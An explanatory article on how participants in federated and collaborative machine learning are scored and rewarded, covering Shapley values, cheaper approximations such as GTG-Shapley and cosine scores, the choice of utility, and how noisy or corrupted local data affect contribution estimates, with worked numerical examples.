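# Why inaccurate contribution estimates undermine fair incentives in collaborative and federated learning

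## How are participants in shared training scored and rewarded?

Federated learning lets several organisations or devices train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each participant trains the model locally on its own records and sends a coordinating server only the resulting changes to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* and proposed it for mobile phones, whose photos and typed messages are useful for training but often too private to upload. Interest soon spread to organisations. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists uses including reinsurance, drug discovery, health records and manufacturing.

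Participants in shared training rarely bring equally good data, and many researchers argue that their rewards should reflect these differences. This requires estimating how much each participant contributed, and the estimates can be wrong.

### One round of training

In each round of training, the server picks participants and sends them the current shared model. Each participant trains the model further on its own data and returns an update, the difference between the model it ended with and the model it received. The server combines the updates using an aggregation rule and applies the result to the shared model.

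The standard aggregation rule is FedAvg, short for federated averaging, which weights each update by the amount of data behind it:

$$M_{\text{new}} = M_{\text{old}} + \frac{d_1 u_1 + d_2 u_2 + \dots + d_n u_n}{d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_n}$$

Here $M_{\text{old}}$ and $M_{\text{new}}$ are the shared model at the start and end of the round, $n$ is the number of participants, $u_i$ is participant $i$'s update, and $d_i$ is the number of training examples that participant holds. The update from a hospital with 6,000 of a federation's 10,000 scans therefore gets a weight of 0.6, whether or not its scans are labeled correctly.

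How easily contributions can be scored depends on the setting. In *cross-device* learning, the participants are phones or sensors, up to ten billion of them by Avent and colleagues' count. A given device will probably take part only once in a task, the server cannot address it individually, and 5 per cent or more of the devices in a round may drop out. In *cross-silo* learning, the participants are between two and a hundred organisations, such as hospitals or banks, that are almost always reachable and that the server can recognise from one round to the next. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) makes roughly the same distinction. Contribution scores are easier to build up in the cross-silo setting because the server sees the same few participants repeatedly. More is also at stake, since losing a single partner can hurt the model.

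### Why participants ask for a reward

Participants take on expenses, work and risk when they join shared training. In *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out that a participant has usually paid to collect its data and may lose a competitive edge by sharing what can be learned from it. Local training also uses computing power and bandwidth. Legal and organisational work adds to the burden. In *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people who work on cross-silo projects. They report that partners have to agree on common data formats, privacy law can differ between provinces of one country, and every partner's legal team has to approve.

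The benefits, by contrast, go to everybody. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, call this combination of private costs and delayed, uncertain, shared gains the participation dilemma. An organisation that spends more on clean data bears the whole expense but gets only part of the benefit. Some participants will be tempted to contribute nothing. Such a free rider can send back the model it has just received, perhaps with a little random noise added to avoid detection, and still get the final model.

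In ordinary federated learning, the server gives every participant the same model, regardless of the quality of its updates. *Towards Fairness-Aware Federated Learning* (Shi, Yu and Leung, 2021) warns that strong contributors may see this as unfair and leave. Kuo and colleagues' interviewees also worried that partners with the least or poorest data gain the most from a shared model.

Working federations mostly deal with the problem by choosing members of similar size, who sign contracts, contribute roughly equal amounts and share one model. This excludes small organisations, including any whose data would complement everyone else's. Working federations rarely score contributions. Kuo and colleagues found only one real-world case, in which academic researchers computed the scores on a system separate from the partners' own network. The methods described below are therefore research proposals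 more than established practice.

### Measuring a contribution

An incentive scheme has two stages, contribution evaluation and reward allocation (Tu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021, *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning*). In the first, the server computes a contribution score for each participant. In the second, a reward rule turns the scores into money or some other benefit. The crudest scores are self-reported, such as the number of training examples a participant says it holds, and are reliable only if participants report honestly. Most research instead tries to measure how much each participant improves the model.

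Scoring participants requires a *utility function* $v(S)$, a number for how good a model the coalition $S$ produces, where a coalition is any subset of the participants. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) gives as common choices the model's accuracy on held-out data or its loss (a measure of prediction error) with the sign reversed. Agreeing on the held-out test data can be hard. Sim and colleagues imagine two hospitals building a diabetes model, one of which cares most about predictions for women and the other about predictions for young patients. No single mix of test patients suits both. Their utility function needs no test data because it measures how much a coalition's data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, though they concede that test accuracy would be preferable if all parties could agree on the test.

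The *marginal contribution* of participant $i$ to a coalition $S$ is the change in utility when $i$ joins:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

The simplest score built on it is the *leave-one-out score*, which compares the full group $N$ with the group minus one participant:

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

*GTG-Shapley* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes three people on a joint project, an example that applies equally well to three participants training a model that scores up to 100 points. Alone, A and B each reach 50, and C reaches 10. A and B together reach only 60, so their data must overlap heavily. C reaches 90 with either A or B, and all three together reach 100.

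The leave-one-out scores are 100 − 90 = 10 for A, 10 for B, and 100 − 60 = 40 for C. They add up to 60, so 40 of the 100 points are credited to nobody. A and B score low because each can substitute for the other. Removing one lowers the model's score only to 90, but removing both would lower it to 10. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) faults leave-one-out for overlooking such interactions between participants' data.

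The *Shapley value*, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, takes all coalitions into account. It is the average amount a participant adds on joining the group, calculated over every order in which the participants could join one at a time (six orders for three participants).

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 50 | 10 | 40 |
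| B, A, C | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 10 | 80 | 10 |
| Average | 35 | 35 | 30 |

In the fifth row, for instance, C arrives first and adds 10, A raises the total from 10 to 90, and B adds the last 10. The averages for A, B and C are 35, 35 and 30, which sum to 100. C now ranks last, whereas leave-one-out ranked it first. The data and models are the same in both calculations, so the choice of score can reverse a ranking even when every utility is known perfectly.

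The general formula groups together the orders in which the same coalition precedes $i$:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of all $n!$ orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For A, the formula adds ⅓ × 50 for joining first, ⅙ × 10 for joining after B, ⅙ × 80 for joining after C and ⅓ × 10 for joining last, and the total is again 35.

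Researchers favour the Shapley value because it is the only score that satisfies four axioms. Scores add up to the total utility (efficiency). Participants with identical marginal contributions get identical scores (symmetry), and a participant that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero (null player). A participant's score under the sum of two utility functions is the sum of its scores under each (additivity). Semivalues are a wider family of scores that satisfy the other three axioms but need not satisfy efficiency.

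### Cheaper scores

Computing exact Shapley values is rarely practical because it requires the utility of all $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ participants. Ten participants form 1,024 coalitions and twenty form more than a million, and the textbook version requires a complete training run for each non-empty coalition.

One way round this is to reuse updates the server already has. In each round it can recombine the updates from any coalition into the model which that coalition would have produced in that round:

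$$M_S = M_{\text{old}} + \frac{\sum_{i \in S} d_i\,u_i}{\sum_{i \in S} d_i}$$

The server tests these recombined models on the reference test set, computes a Shapley value for each round, and sums or averages the values over all rounds, so participants don't have to do any extra training. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) calls the result the multi-round Shapley value. It measures something somewhat different from the Shapley value under full retraining because in round 50, for example, "C alone" means C's update applied to a model that A and B have already been improving for 49 rounds.

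The method also requires the server to see each update separately. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protection, reveals only the sum of the updates, so the server cannot build most of the recombined models. Each participant then computes its own leave-one-out score and reports it to the server. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* observes that a selfish participant can exploit this self-reporting.

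Without retraining, the number of coalitions still doubles with every new participant. In a test with ten participants and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues found that about 98.5 per cent of the computing time went into testing recombined models. Their method, GTG-Shapley (guided truncation gradient Shapley), cuts the number of tests. If a round has barely changed the shared model's utility, the server skips it and everyone scores zero for that round. Otherwise, the server samples some of the possible joining orders and adds participants one by one. Once the coalition's model is nearly as good as the full group's, the server stops testing and gives the remaining participants no credit for that order. Early joiners collect most of the credit, as the table above suggests, so participants take turns in the first few positions rather than leaving the order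 entirely to chance, which might always place someone near the back.

In the 2021 experiments, GTG-Shapley was 7.4 times as fast as the best competing method when all ten participants held equal amounts of similar data. It stayed within 0.01 of the fully retrained Shapley values in four of five data settings. The exception was the setting where participants held different mixes of digits, a type of non-IID data (local data whose distribution differs between participants). Those experiments all used FedAvg. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) still treated GTG-Shapley as a state-of-the-art approximation but found that contribution scores shift substantially when the server uses a more advanced aggregation rule, such as Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its neighbours.

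A much cheaper score needs no test set at all. In 2021 Xu, Lyu and colleagues, in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, proposed to compare the direction of a participant's update $u_i$ with the direction of the aggregate $u_N$:

$$\psi_i = \cos(u_i, u_N) = \frac{\langle u_i, u_N \rangle}{\|u_i\|\,\|u_N\|}$$

The result is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they conflict. The server needs only one such calculation per participant in each round, instead of a test for every coalition. Xu and colleagues tried it on five participants with 600 MNIST images each, three of whom had 20, 40 and 60 per cent of their labels corrupted. Those three averaged 0.194, 0.088 and 0.043 respectively, compared with 0.331 and 0.342 for the two with clean labels, so scores fell as the share of corrupted labels rose.

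That is a favourable case because the participants had similar data apart from the corrupted labels. The cosine score measures agreement with the group, which may be a poor measure of value when participants' data differ. Liu and colleagues object that a participant with complementary knowledge is often worth more than one whose update resembles everyone else's. In the three-participant example, C would be the participant with complementary knowledge. Participants can also manipulate the score. Pejo and colleagues describe a 2024 attack called ACE, in which a participant without good data raises its cosine score by predicting the next aggregate model.

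### Money, models and access

The obvious reward is money, offered before training or divided afterwards. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, see two practical obstacles to paying afterwards. First, it is unclear who should supply the money and how much a model update is worth. Second, participants have to join without knowing when they will be paid or how much. Participants also don't always want money, and a hospital, for example, may care mainly about better predictions.

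Some schemes reward participants with model quality, so a participant with a higher score gets a better model. Sim and colleagues train a separate model for each participant on everyone's data, but add random noise to the other participants' data. With no noise, the participant receives the best model the group can produce, and with unlimited noise it receives nothing beyond what its own data would give. Xu and colleagues instead adjust the rewards during training. Before a participant downloads the aggregate update, the server sets the smallest entries to zero, and it removes more of them for participants with lower scores. In an experiment with five participants, the three with corrupted labels lost 34.9, 67.6 and 83.0 per cent of the entries on average, while the two with clean labels lost 3.5 and 1.1 per cent. Participants with poorer labels ended up with final models that were further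 from the server's.

Early access to the latest model is another kind of reward. In the scheme of Lin and colleagues, the server spends a number of rounds estimating contributions, then synchronises high scorers with the latest model more often, while low scorers work with an outdated version for longer. All participants can eventually reach an equally good model. The scheme allows this because permanently worse models would widen the gap between rich and poor participants and might drive the poorer ones away, together with their data.

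Models can be copied without limit, as *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) stresses, so giving one participant a good model takes nothing from another. The rewards together can therefore be worth far more than $v(N)$, whereas a sum of money has to be divided among the participants.

### What counts as a fair reward

Sim and colleagues state four conditions for fair rewards. A participant whose data improve no coalition's model receives nothing. Two participants who improve every coalition's model equally receive equal rewards. If participant $i$ adds at least as much as participant $j$ to every coalition and more to at least one, $i$ receives more. If $i$'s data become more valuable to some coalition and less valuable to none, all else unchanged, $i$'s reward rises unless $i$ already receives the best reward available.

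Leave-one-out scores violate the last two conditions. Suppose that in the three-participant example A and C together reached 95 instead of 90. A is now more useful to C, but A's leave-one-out score stays at 100 − 90 = 10 because the calculation doesn't use the result for A and C together. A's Shapley value rises by ⅙ × 5, or about 0.8.

Rewards that are proportional to Shapley values meet all four conditions. Sim and colleagues call a set of rewards $r_i$ *Shapley fair* if there is one constant $k > 0$ such that, for every participant,

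$$r_i = k\,\phi_i$$

Proportionality can clash with the participants' interests, however. Take two participants whose data are worth 7 and 5 separately and 8 together. Their Shapley values are 5 and 3. If the stronger one receives the full model, worth 8, then $k$ is 8/5 and the weaker one receives a model worth 4.8, which is less than the 5 it could have had by staying at home. To repair this, Sim and colleagues soften the rule to

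$$r_i = \left(\frac{\phi_i}{\phi^*}\right)^{\rho} v(N)$$

where $\phi^*$ is the largest Shapley value in the group and $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\rho = 1$ rewards are strictly proportional, and at $\rho = 0$ everyone gets the same model. In the two-participant case, $\rho = 0.9$ already lifts the weaker reward to about 5.05, enough to make joining worthwhile, and the stronger participant still comes out ahead.

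How to measure improvement is open to dispute. *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* replaces differences in utility with proportional gains, on the grounds that subtraction undervalues a participant who doubles a weak coalition's utility from 10 to 20 compared with one who raises a strong coalition's utility from 80 to 95.

All of these conditions refer to the coalition utilities $v(S)$ and the resulting Shapley values $\phi_i$. In practice, the server uses its contribution scores in the reward rule instead of $\phi_i$. The rewards are then fair relative to the scores, so they are fair relative to the actual contributions only as far as the scores are accurate.

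## What is a contribution estimate supposed to be accurate to?

A contribution score can only be wrong relative to some reference, and researchers use different ones, so the same score can look accurate in one study and poor in another. *TRIP-Shapley* (Anada, Kaneko and colleagues, 2025), which studies federated learning without a central server, states that contribution has no "universally established ground truth" and uses the Shapley value as its reference because earlier work did. Other researchers compare scores with a long-run average, the size of each participant's dataset, or the amount of noise the researchers themselves added.

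### Candidates for the true contribution

The usual gold standard is the Shapley value under full retraining. Liu and colleagues define the utility behind it as the test performance of a model trained from scratch on the coalition's data, always from the same starting point:

$$v(S) = V\bigl(\mathcal{A}(M_0, D_S)\bigr)$$

Here $D_S$ is the coalition's combined data, $M_0$ the initial model, $\mathcal{A}$ the training procedure and $V$ the performance on test data. The definition is easy to interpret because $v(S)$ is the performance the members of $S$ would have achieved if nobody else had joined. But it requires so many training runs that it is practical only for small groups.

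*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) computed the Shapley value for nine participants by retraining a model for each of their 511 non-empty coalitions. It used three medical image datasets and CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The multi-round Shapley value, which recombines existing updates instead of retraining, ranked the participants in almost the same order, with a rank correlation between 0.966 and 0.996 (1 means the same order). It is therefore a reasonable stand-in for retraining, at least for small groups whose server averages the updates.

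Lin and colleagues use a long-run average instead. They compute a Shapley value $\phi_{i,l}$ in every round $l$ and define participant $i$'s true contribution as

$$\psi_i^* = \lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{1}{t} \sum_{l=0}^{t} \phi_{i,l}$$

They assume this limit exists because the averages stabilized in their experiments, and in practice they use the last round's average in its place. A score that matches this reference has stabilized, but a score with a constant bias would also stabilize.

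Their utility differs from test accuracy, too. It is the inner product of the coalition's update with the whole group's update, so it measures agreement. Since a coalition's update is a weighted sum of its members' updates, each participant adds the same amount to every coalition, and the Shapley value reduces to

$$\phi_i = p_i\,\langle u_i, u_N \rangle$$

where $p_i$ is the participant's share of the data. Overlap between participants then costs them nothing. In the earlier three-participant example, A and B lost credit because each could substitute for the other, but under this utility they would gain from pulling in the same direction.

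Dataset size is the simplest reference. Some schemes treat the number of training examples as the contribution, assuming, as Liu and colleagues put it, that more data lead to a better model. A count is easy to obtain, but it is the same for 1,000 correctly labelled scans, 1,000 mislabelled ones and 1,000 copies of scans that another hospital already has.

Experimenters can also create a reference by corrupting data on purpose. In one experiment, Pejo and colleagues took five participants with similar data and randomly reassigned 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of their labels, respectively. This makes the right order obvious, but it doesn't determine how much a participant with 50 per cent random labels should earn compared with one whose labels are clean. Even the order holds only if the participants are otherwise alike. A hospital with some wrong labels and the only scans of a rare disease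 may be worth more than one with perfect labels and common cases. Outside a simulation, nobody knows how much noise each participant's data contains.

The cosine score shows how much the reference matters. In the label-noise experiment by Pejo and colleagues, where participants had similar data, a cosine-based score under FedAvg fell as the share of random labels rose. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues gave their participants different mixes of classes and compared a cosine score with the multi-round Shapley value. The rank correlation was between 0.00 and 0.21, little better than chance. (Their formula compares whole models instead of updates, which may blur the differences between participants.)

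### Two scores for the same participants

Pejo and colleagues also divided CIFAR-10 very unevenly among five participants, trained with FedAvg, and scored each participant with both GTG-Shapley and a cosine-based method smoothed over the rounds. They scaled each method's scores to add up to 1 and repeated the experiment ten times.

| Share of the data | Cosine-based score | GTG-Shapley |
|---|---|---|
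| 51.1% | .556 ± .001 | .187 ± .030 |
| 18.5% | .170 ± .000 | .201 ± .022 |
| 14.0% | .128 ± .000 | .195 ± .019 |
| 10.3% | .091 ± .000 | .219 ± .028 |
| 6.1% | .054 ± .000 | .198 ± .028 |

If $10,000 were divided according to the scores, the largest data holder would receive $5,560 under the first and $1,870 under the second. The smallest would receive $540 under the first and $1,980 under the second.

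Pejo and colleagues suggest that, in this setting, the cosine-based score mainly measures the quantity of data and GTG-Shapley mainly measures its quality. If so, neither method is wrong, and the participants have to decide whether to reward quantity or quality. But there is little evidence for either part of this interpretation.

A cosine score can follow data shares for a purely mechanical reason. FedAvg weights each update by dataset size, so the aggregate leans towards the largest participant. Suppose that all updates had the same length and were at right angles to each other. Participant $i$'s cosine with the aggregate would then be

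$$\cos(u_i, u_N) = \frac{p_i}{\sqrt{p_1^2 + \dots + p_n^2}}$$

When scaled to add up to 1, these cosines exactly equal the participants' shares of the data, even if the largest participant's photographs are useless. Pejo and colleagues transform the cosines further, so this idealised case can't fully explain their figures, but it shows that contribution estimates can match dataset size without measuring the data's value.

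The gap between the GTG-Shapley scores of .187 and .198 is well within the spread between runs, so the experiment doesn't show that the smallest holder contributed more than the largest. All five scores are close to .2, which could mean that the participants' data were equally good or that the score was insensitive to differences between them. The score may understate quantity, because GTG-Shapley reuses updates from the shared training and a participant with few photographs never has to train a model alone. Under full retraining it would, and a participant with eight times as many photographs would probably do much better. Full retraining takes only 31 runs with five participants, and the results would help show which explanation is right.

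### The choice of utility

Even a Shapley value computed by retraining depends on how the server measures model quality. In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) compared accuracy with the F1 score, two common measures for yes-or-no predictions. The F1 score balances missed positives against false alarms. They scored 100 individual data points in each dataset, but the same mathematics applies to participants.

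Let $\lambda$ be the share of test cases that a model correctly labels positive, $\gamma$ the share it labels positive at all, and $q$ the share that really are positive. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - q + 2\lambda - \gamma, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\lambda}{q + \gamma} \approx \frac{2}{q}\,\lambda$$

where the approximation holds when $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are small. By additivity, a data point's Shapley value for accuracy is twice its value for $\lambda$ minus its value for $\gamma$. Its value for F1 is roughly proportional to its value for $\lambda$ alone. Suppose point X has values of 0.02 for $\lambda$ and 0.03 for $\gamma$, while point Y has 0.01 and 0. Under accuracy X gets 0.01 and Y gets 0.02, so Y ranks first. Under F1, X ranks first.

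Such reversals are common in some datasets and rare in others. Tamine and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For Shapley values, the correlation between the accuracy and F1 rankings was 0.95 on the Breast dataset, but −0.19 on Titanic and −0.47 on Credit. On those two datasets, points that ranked high under accuracy tended to rank low under F1.

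They also propose a robustness measure, $R_p$. Each utility corresponds to a pair of weights on $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, which one can draw as a direction on a circle. $R_p$ records how far one has to turn from a starting direction before $p$ pairs of data points have swapped places:

$$R_p = \frac{\text{average angle before } p \text{ swaps}}{\pi/4}$$

The average runs over all starting directions, and its largest possible value is $\pi/4$. A result near 1 means the ranking hardly depends on the utility, and a result near 0 means a slight change in the utility reshuffles the ranking. With 100 points there are 4,950 pairs, so 500 swaps lower Kendall's correlation by about 0.2.

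The Banzhaf value, a semivalue that weights all coalitions equally, was the most robust in nearly every test. On Credit, its rankings under accuracy and F1 had a correlation of 0.87. Most coalitions are mid-sized, and on Titanic, for example, $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ agree best about which points are useful at those sizes. Robustness makes the choice of utility matter less, but it doesn't make the ranking correct. Rankings may also change less between utilities when each participant holds thousands of records.

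Other choices, such as how to value small coalitions, are easier to overlook. In *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, Diehl and Wilson (2025) give the example of a linear regression with 100 variables and 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records the regression has no unique solution, so the analyst has to either use another method for small coalitions or treat them as worthless. Both options are defensible, and neither affects the model trained on all the data. They point out that a widely used software package ignores coalitions of fewer than five data points by default.

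In the three-participant example, A and B each reached 50 points alone and C reached 10. Suppose the server decides that no single participant has enough data for a usable model and sets all three utilities to 0. The scores for the pairs and the full model, which scores 100, stay the same. The Shapley values for A, B and C change from 35, 35 and 30 to 28.3, 28.3 and 43.3, so C moves from last place to first.

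Whoever sets the utility can exploit this freedom. Diehl and Wilson describe algorithms that need little computation to search through plausible utilities for one that favours a chosen group. Even an honest server has no principled way to pick a utility, but fixing it before anyone has seen the scores would at least prevent this kind of manipulation.

### Contributions to several qualities

A federation may want more from its model than accuracy. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, scored the same participants on four qualities:

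- *Accuracy* is the share of test cases the model gets right.
- *Noise tolerance* is the share of predictions that stay the same when random noise is added to the input.
- *Attack resistance* is the share of correct predictions that survive small, deliberately misleading changes to the input.
- *Group fairness* is 1 minus the gap between two groups in how often the model predicts a given outcome.

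The experiments used GTG-Shapley with photographs, film reviews and census records. The reviews had no group labels, so they had no fairness score. With 20 participants, the rank correlation between the accuracy scores and each of the other scores was always below 0.1 in absolute value, so a participant's usefulness for accuracy gave almost no indication of its usefulness on the other measures.

Pejo concludes that the qualities are largely independent, but the results with four participants are less clear. Of the 16 correlations in that setting, 11 were above 0.1 in absolute value. The strongest, −0.39, was between accuracy and attack resistance on photographs divided unevenly among the participants. A negative correlation makes sense here because the model became much easier to fool as training made it more accurate. Participants who speed up learning may therefore also speed up the loss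 of attack resistance.

The near-zero correlations with 20 participants are also weaker evidence than they look. Individual scores shrink as the group grows, and Pejo notes that most of the scores varied a lot. Random error pulls correlations towards zero even when the underlying contributions are related. Still, participants who make the model safer or fairer can go unrewarded if rewards depend on accuracy alone.

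Combining the qualities is simple once the members agree on how to weight them. If they value accuracy three times as much as attack resistance, additivity implies that a participant's Shapley value for the combination is 0.75 times its value for accuracy plus 0.25 times its value for resistance.

### When the data are a random draw

All the definitions so far treat each participant's dataset as fixed. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (Jia and Pei, 2026) treats it as a random sample from a larger source. In its example, hospitals sell access to patient records for a model that predicts readmissions. For privacy and licensing reasons, each hospital supplies a random batch of 500 records per query. A second query returns different records, so the Shapley values change even if the market operator calculates them exactly both times.

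A small worked example has three participants and two draws:

| | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draw | 2.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| Second draw | 2.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.75 | 3.50 |
| Variance | 0.125 | 1.125 | 2.000 |

Participant 3 ranks first in one draw and participant 2 in the other. Jia and Pei propose reporting both the expected Shapley value and its variance, so that a buyer can tell a lasting contribution from a lucky batch.

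Whether the variation counts as error depends on what the reward is for. If the buyer pays for the batch it received, the Shapley value of that batch is the right reference, and a different value next time is no mistake. If the reward is for the hospital as a continuing source of data, the expected value is the reference, and a single draw can be far off. Averaging over $m$ independent draws reduces the variance of the estimate to

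$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\phi_i)}{m}$$

In Jia and Pei's regression tests, increasing the number of draws from 10 to 200 cut it by about 94 or 95 per cent, as the formula predicts. However, each draw requires valuing the coalitions again, which is practical for small regressions but much less so for large federated models.

### Measuring the error

Once there is a reference, researchers mostly use four measures of how close a score comes to it. *Rank correlation* compares only the order. Besides Kendall's version, the most common is Spearman's:

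$$1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between participant $i$'s two ranks. Both versions run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one.

*Recall* is the share of known bad participants who receive the lowest scores. Lin and colleagues corrupted a fifth of the labels held by 9 of 30 participants. If seven of those nine were among the nine lowest scorers, recall would be 78 per cent, whereas random scoring would give an average recall of 30 per cent. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that recall can't be used in a real federation because the true noise is unknown.

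The other two measures compare amounts. With $s_i$ as the score and $\phi_i$ as the reference value, the *average distance* (strictly, the root mean square) and the *worst single-participant error* are

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - \phi_i)^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_i |s_i - \phi_i|$$

A score can rank everyone correctly and still pay them wrongly. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues contrast shares of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35 with shares of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97, which have the same order. Take the first set as the true contributions to a project that pays out $10,000, and add a second score that merely swaps the two lowest participants:

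| | Participant 1 | Participant 2 | Participant 3 | Spearman correlation | Average distance | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True contribution | $3,200 | $3,300 | $3,500 | | | |
| Score with the right order | $100 | $200 | $9,700 | 1 | $4,384 | $6,200 |
| Score with two ranks swapped | $3,300 | $3,200 | $3,500 | 0.5 | $82 | $100 |

The first score has a perfect rank correlation and the second a mediocre one, yet two participants each lose $3,100 under the first, while only $100 moves under the second. Rank correlation is a suitable test if the server only wants to exclude the weakest participants, but the distances matter more for proportional payments.

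Distances are hard to compare between papers because researchers scale the scores differently. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues subtract the lowest score from all of them, then divide by the mean of the results. That turns the nearly equal shares of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35 into 0, 0.75 and 2.25, so small differences look large. The average distance can also be small when the error for one participant is serious. In a federation of 25, one participant could lose 5 per cent of the total payout, more than its share under an equal split, while the average distance is about 1 per cent.

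## What do noisy or corrupted local data do to the scores?

Noisy or corrupted data lower what a participant contributes, and an accurate score should fall accordingly. For example, a lower score may be correct for a hospital whose scans are mislabelled. Bad data also make the contribution harder to measure, because noisy updates vary more from one training run to the next and can distort the aggregate that some methods compare them with.

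Some schemes depend on scores falling reliably as data quality drops. *Addressing Data Quality Decompensation in Federated Learning via Dynamic Client Selection* (2025) bases participants' reputations on exact Shapley values, on the grounds that better data produce larger contributions. Experiments with known amounts of noise give some reason to doubt this.

### How corruption changes an update

In *Lightweight and Robust Federated Data Valuation*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe what a noisy participant sends as the gradient it should have computed plus an error:

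$$g_i = \nabla F_i(w) + \delta_i$$

The gradient $\nabla F_i(w)$ is the direction in which participant $i$'s loss rises fastest from the current model $w$, and training moves the model in the opposite direction. The damage from an error $\delta_i$ in this gradient depends on whether the error averages out over many examples or consistently points in the same direction.

Symmetric label noise does some of each. Suppose that a participant's labels come from $C$ classes, and that each label has a probability $\varepsilon$ of being replaced by a random draw from all $C$. Write $g(x, y)$ for the gradient on an example $x$ with label $y$. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ the example contributes its clean gradient, and otherwise it contributes the gradient for a random label. The expected gradient is therefore a mixture:

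$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde g] = (1-\varepsilon)\,\bar g_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\bar g_{\text{random}}$$

With the usual cross-entropy loss, $\bar g_{\text{random}}$ pushes the model towards giving every class the same probability. An untrained model is already close to that, so early in training the random part is near zero and the expected update is mostly a scaled-down version of the clean update. Later, when the model makes confident predictions, the random part counteracts what it has learned.

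The noise also adds variance. For an average over $d$ independent examples, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{d}\Bigl[(1-\varepsilon)V_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon V_{\text{random}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\|\bar g_{\text{clean}} - \bar g_{\text{random}}\|^2\Bigr]$$

where $V_{\text{clean}}$ and $V_{\text{random}}$ are the variances of the two kinds of single-example gradient. The last term is the extra variance from mixing two kinds of label. $V_{\text{random}}$ also tends to exceed $V_{\text{clean}}$ once the model fits the data, since wrong labels then produce large gradients. Even if the total variance stayed the same, a participant with half its labels randomised would need four times as many examples early in training to match the signal-to-noise ratio of a clean participant.

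Feature noise leaves the labels alone and disturbs the inputs, as a badly calibrated scanner would. Its effect is easiest to see in a linear model with weights $w$ and a squared-error loss. If each input has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected gradient becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde g] = \bar g_{\text{clean}} + \sigma^2 w$$

The extra term pulls every weight towards zero. With a single input of variance 1 and noise of the same variance, the participant would learn half the true slope. More data would not help, because the error is the same on average for every example. Deep networks have no equally simple formula.

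The effect of missing values depends on how the participant handles them. If it drops incomplete records, it has fewer examples and a noisier update. If it fills each gap with the average, the filled-in records carry no information about that input. In a linear model with inputs centred on zero, random gaps in 30 per cent of the records shrink the initial gradient for that input's weight by 30 per cent. Gaps that follow a pattern are worse because they cause a consistent error in the update. For example, if doctors order a blood test only for patients who look ill, filling in the average makes healthy patients look as ill as the tested ones.

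Participants can deliberately corrupt their contributions in many ways. A label-flipping participant trains on wrong labels, and if it always swaps the same classes, the errors add up instead of cancelling. A gradient-flipping participant reverses the sign of its update, which pushes the model the wrong way. Others add random noise to their updates or train on adversarial samples, which are inputs with small changes designed to fool the model. Tang and colleagues observe that adversarial samples can leave the direction of an update almost unchanged, which makes them hard to detect by direction alone.

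### From one update to every coalition

With five participants, each belongs to 16 of the 31 non-empty coalitions, so one participant's corrupted update changes the utility of all 16. When participants hold equal amounts of data and the server averages their updates, an error $\delta_i$ in participant $i$'s update becomes $\delta_i / k$ in the average for a coalition of $k$ members. If the error is random, the expected rise in loss is roughly proportional to the squared length of the averaged error, $\|\delta_i\|^2/k^2$. The same error therefore raises the expected loss about 25 times as much when the participant is alone as when it is one of five.

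The other participants' scores change too. Take two participants whose models reach 80 points separately and 84 together. Their Shapley values are 42 each. Now corrupt B's labels so that B alone reaches 40 and the pair reaches 76. The new values are

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(80) + \tfrac{1}{2}(76-40) = 58, \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(40) + \tfrac{1}{2}(76-80) = 18$$

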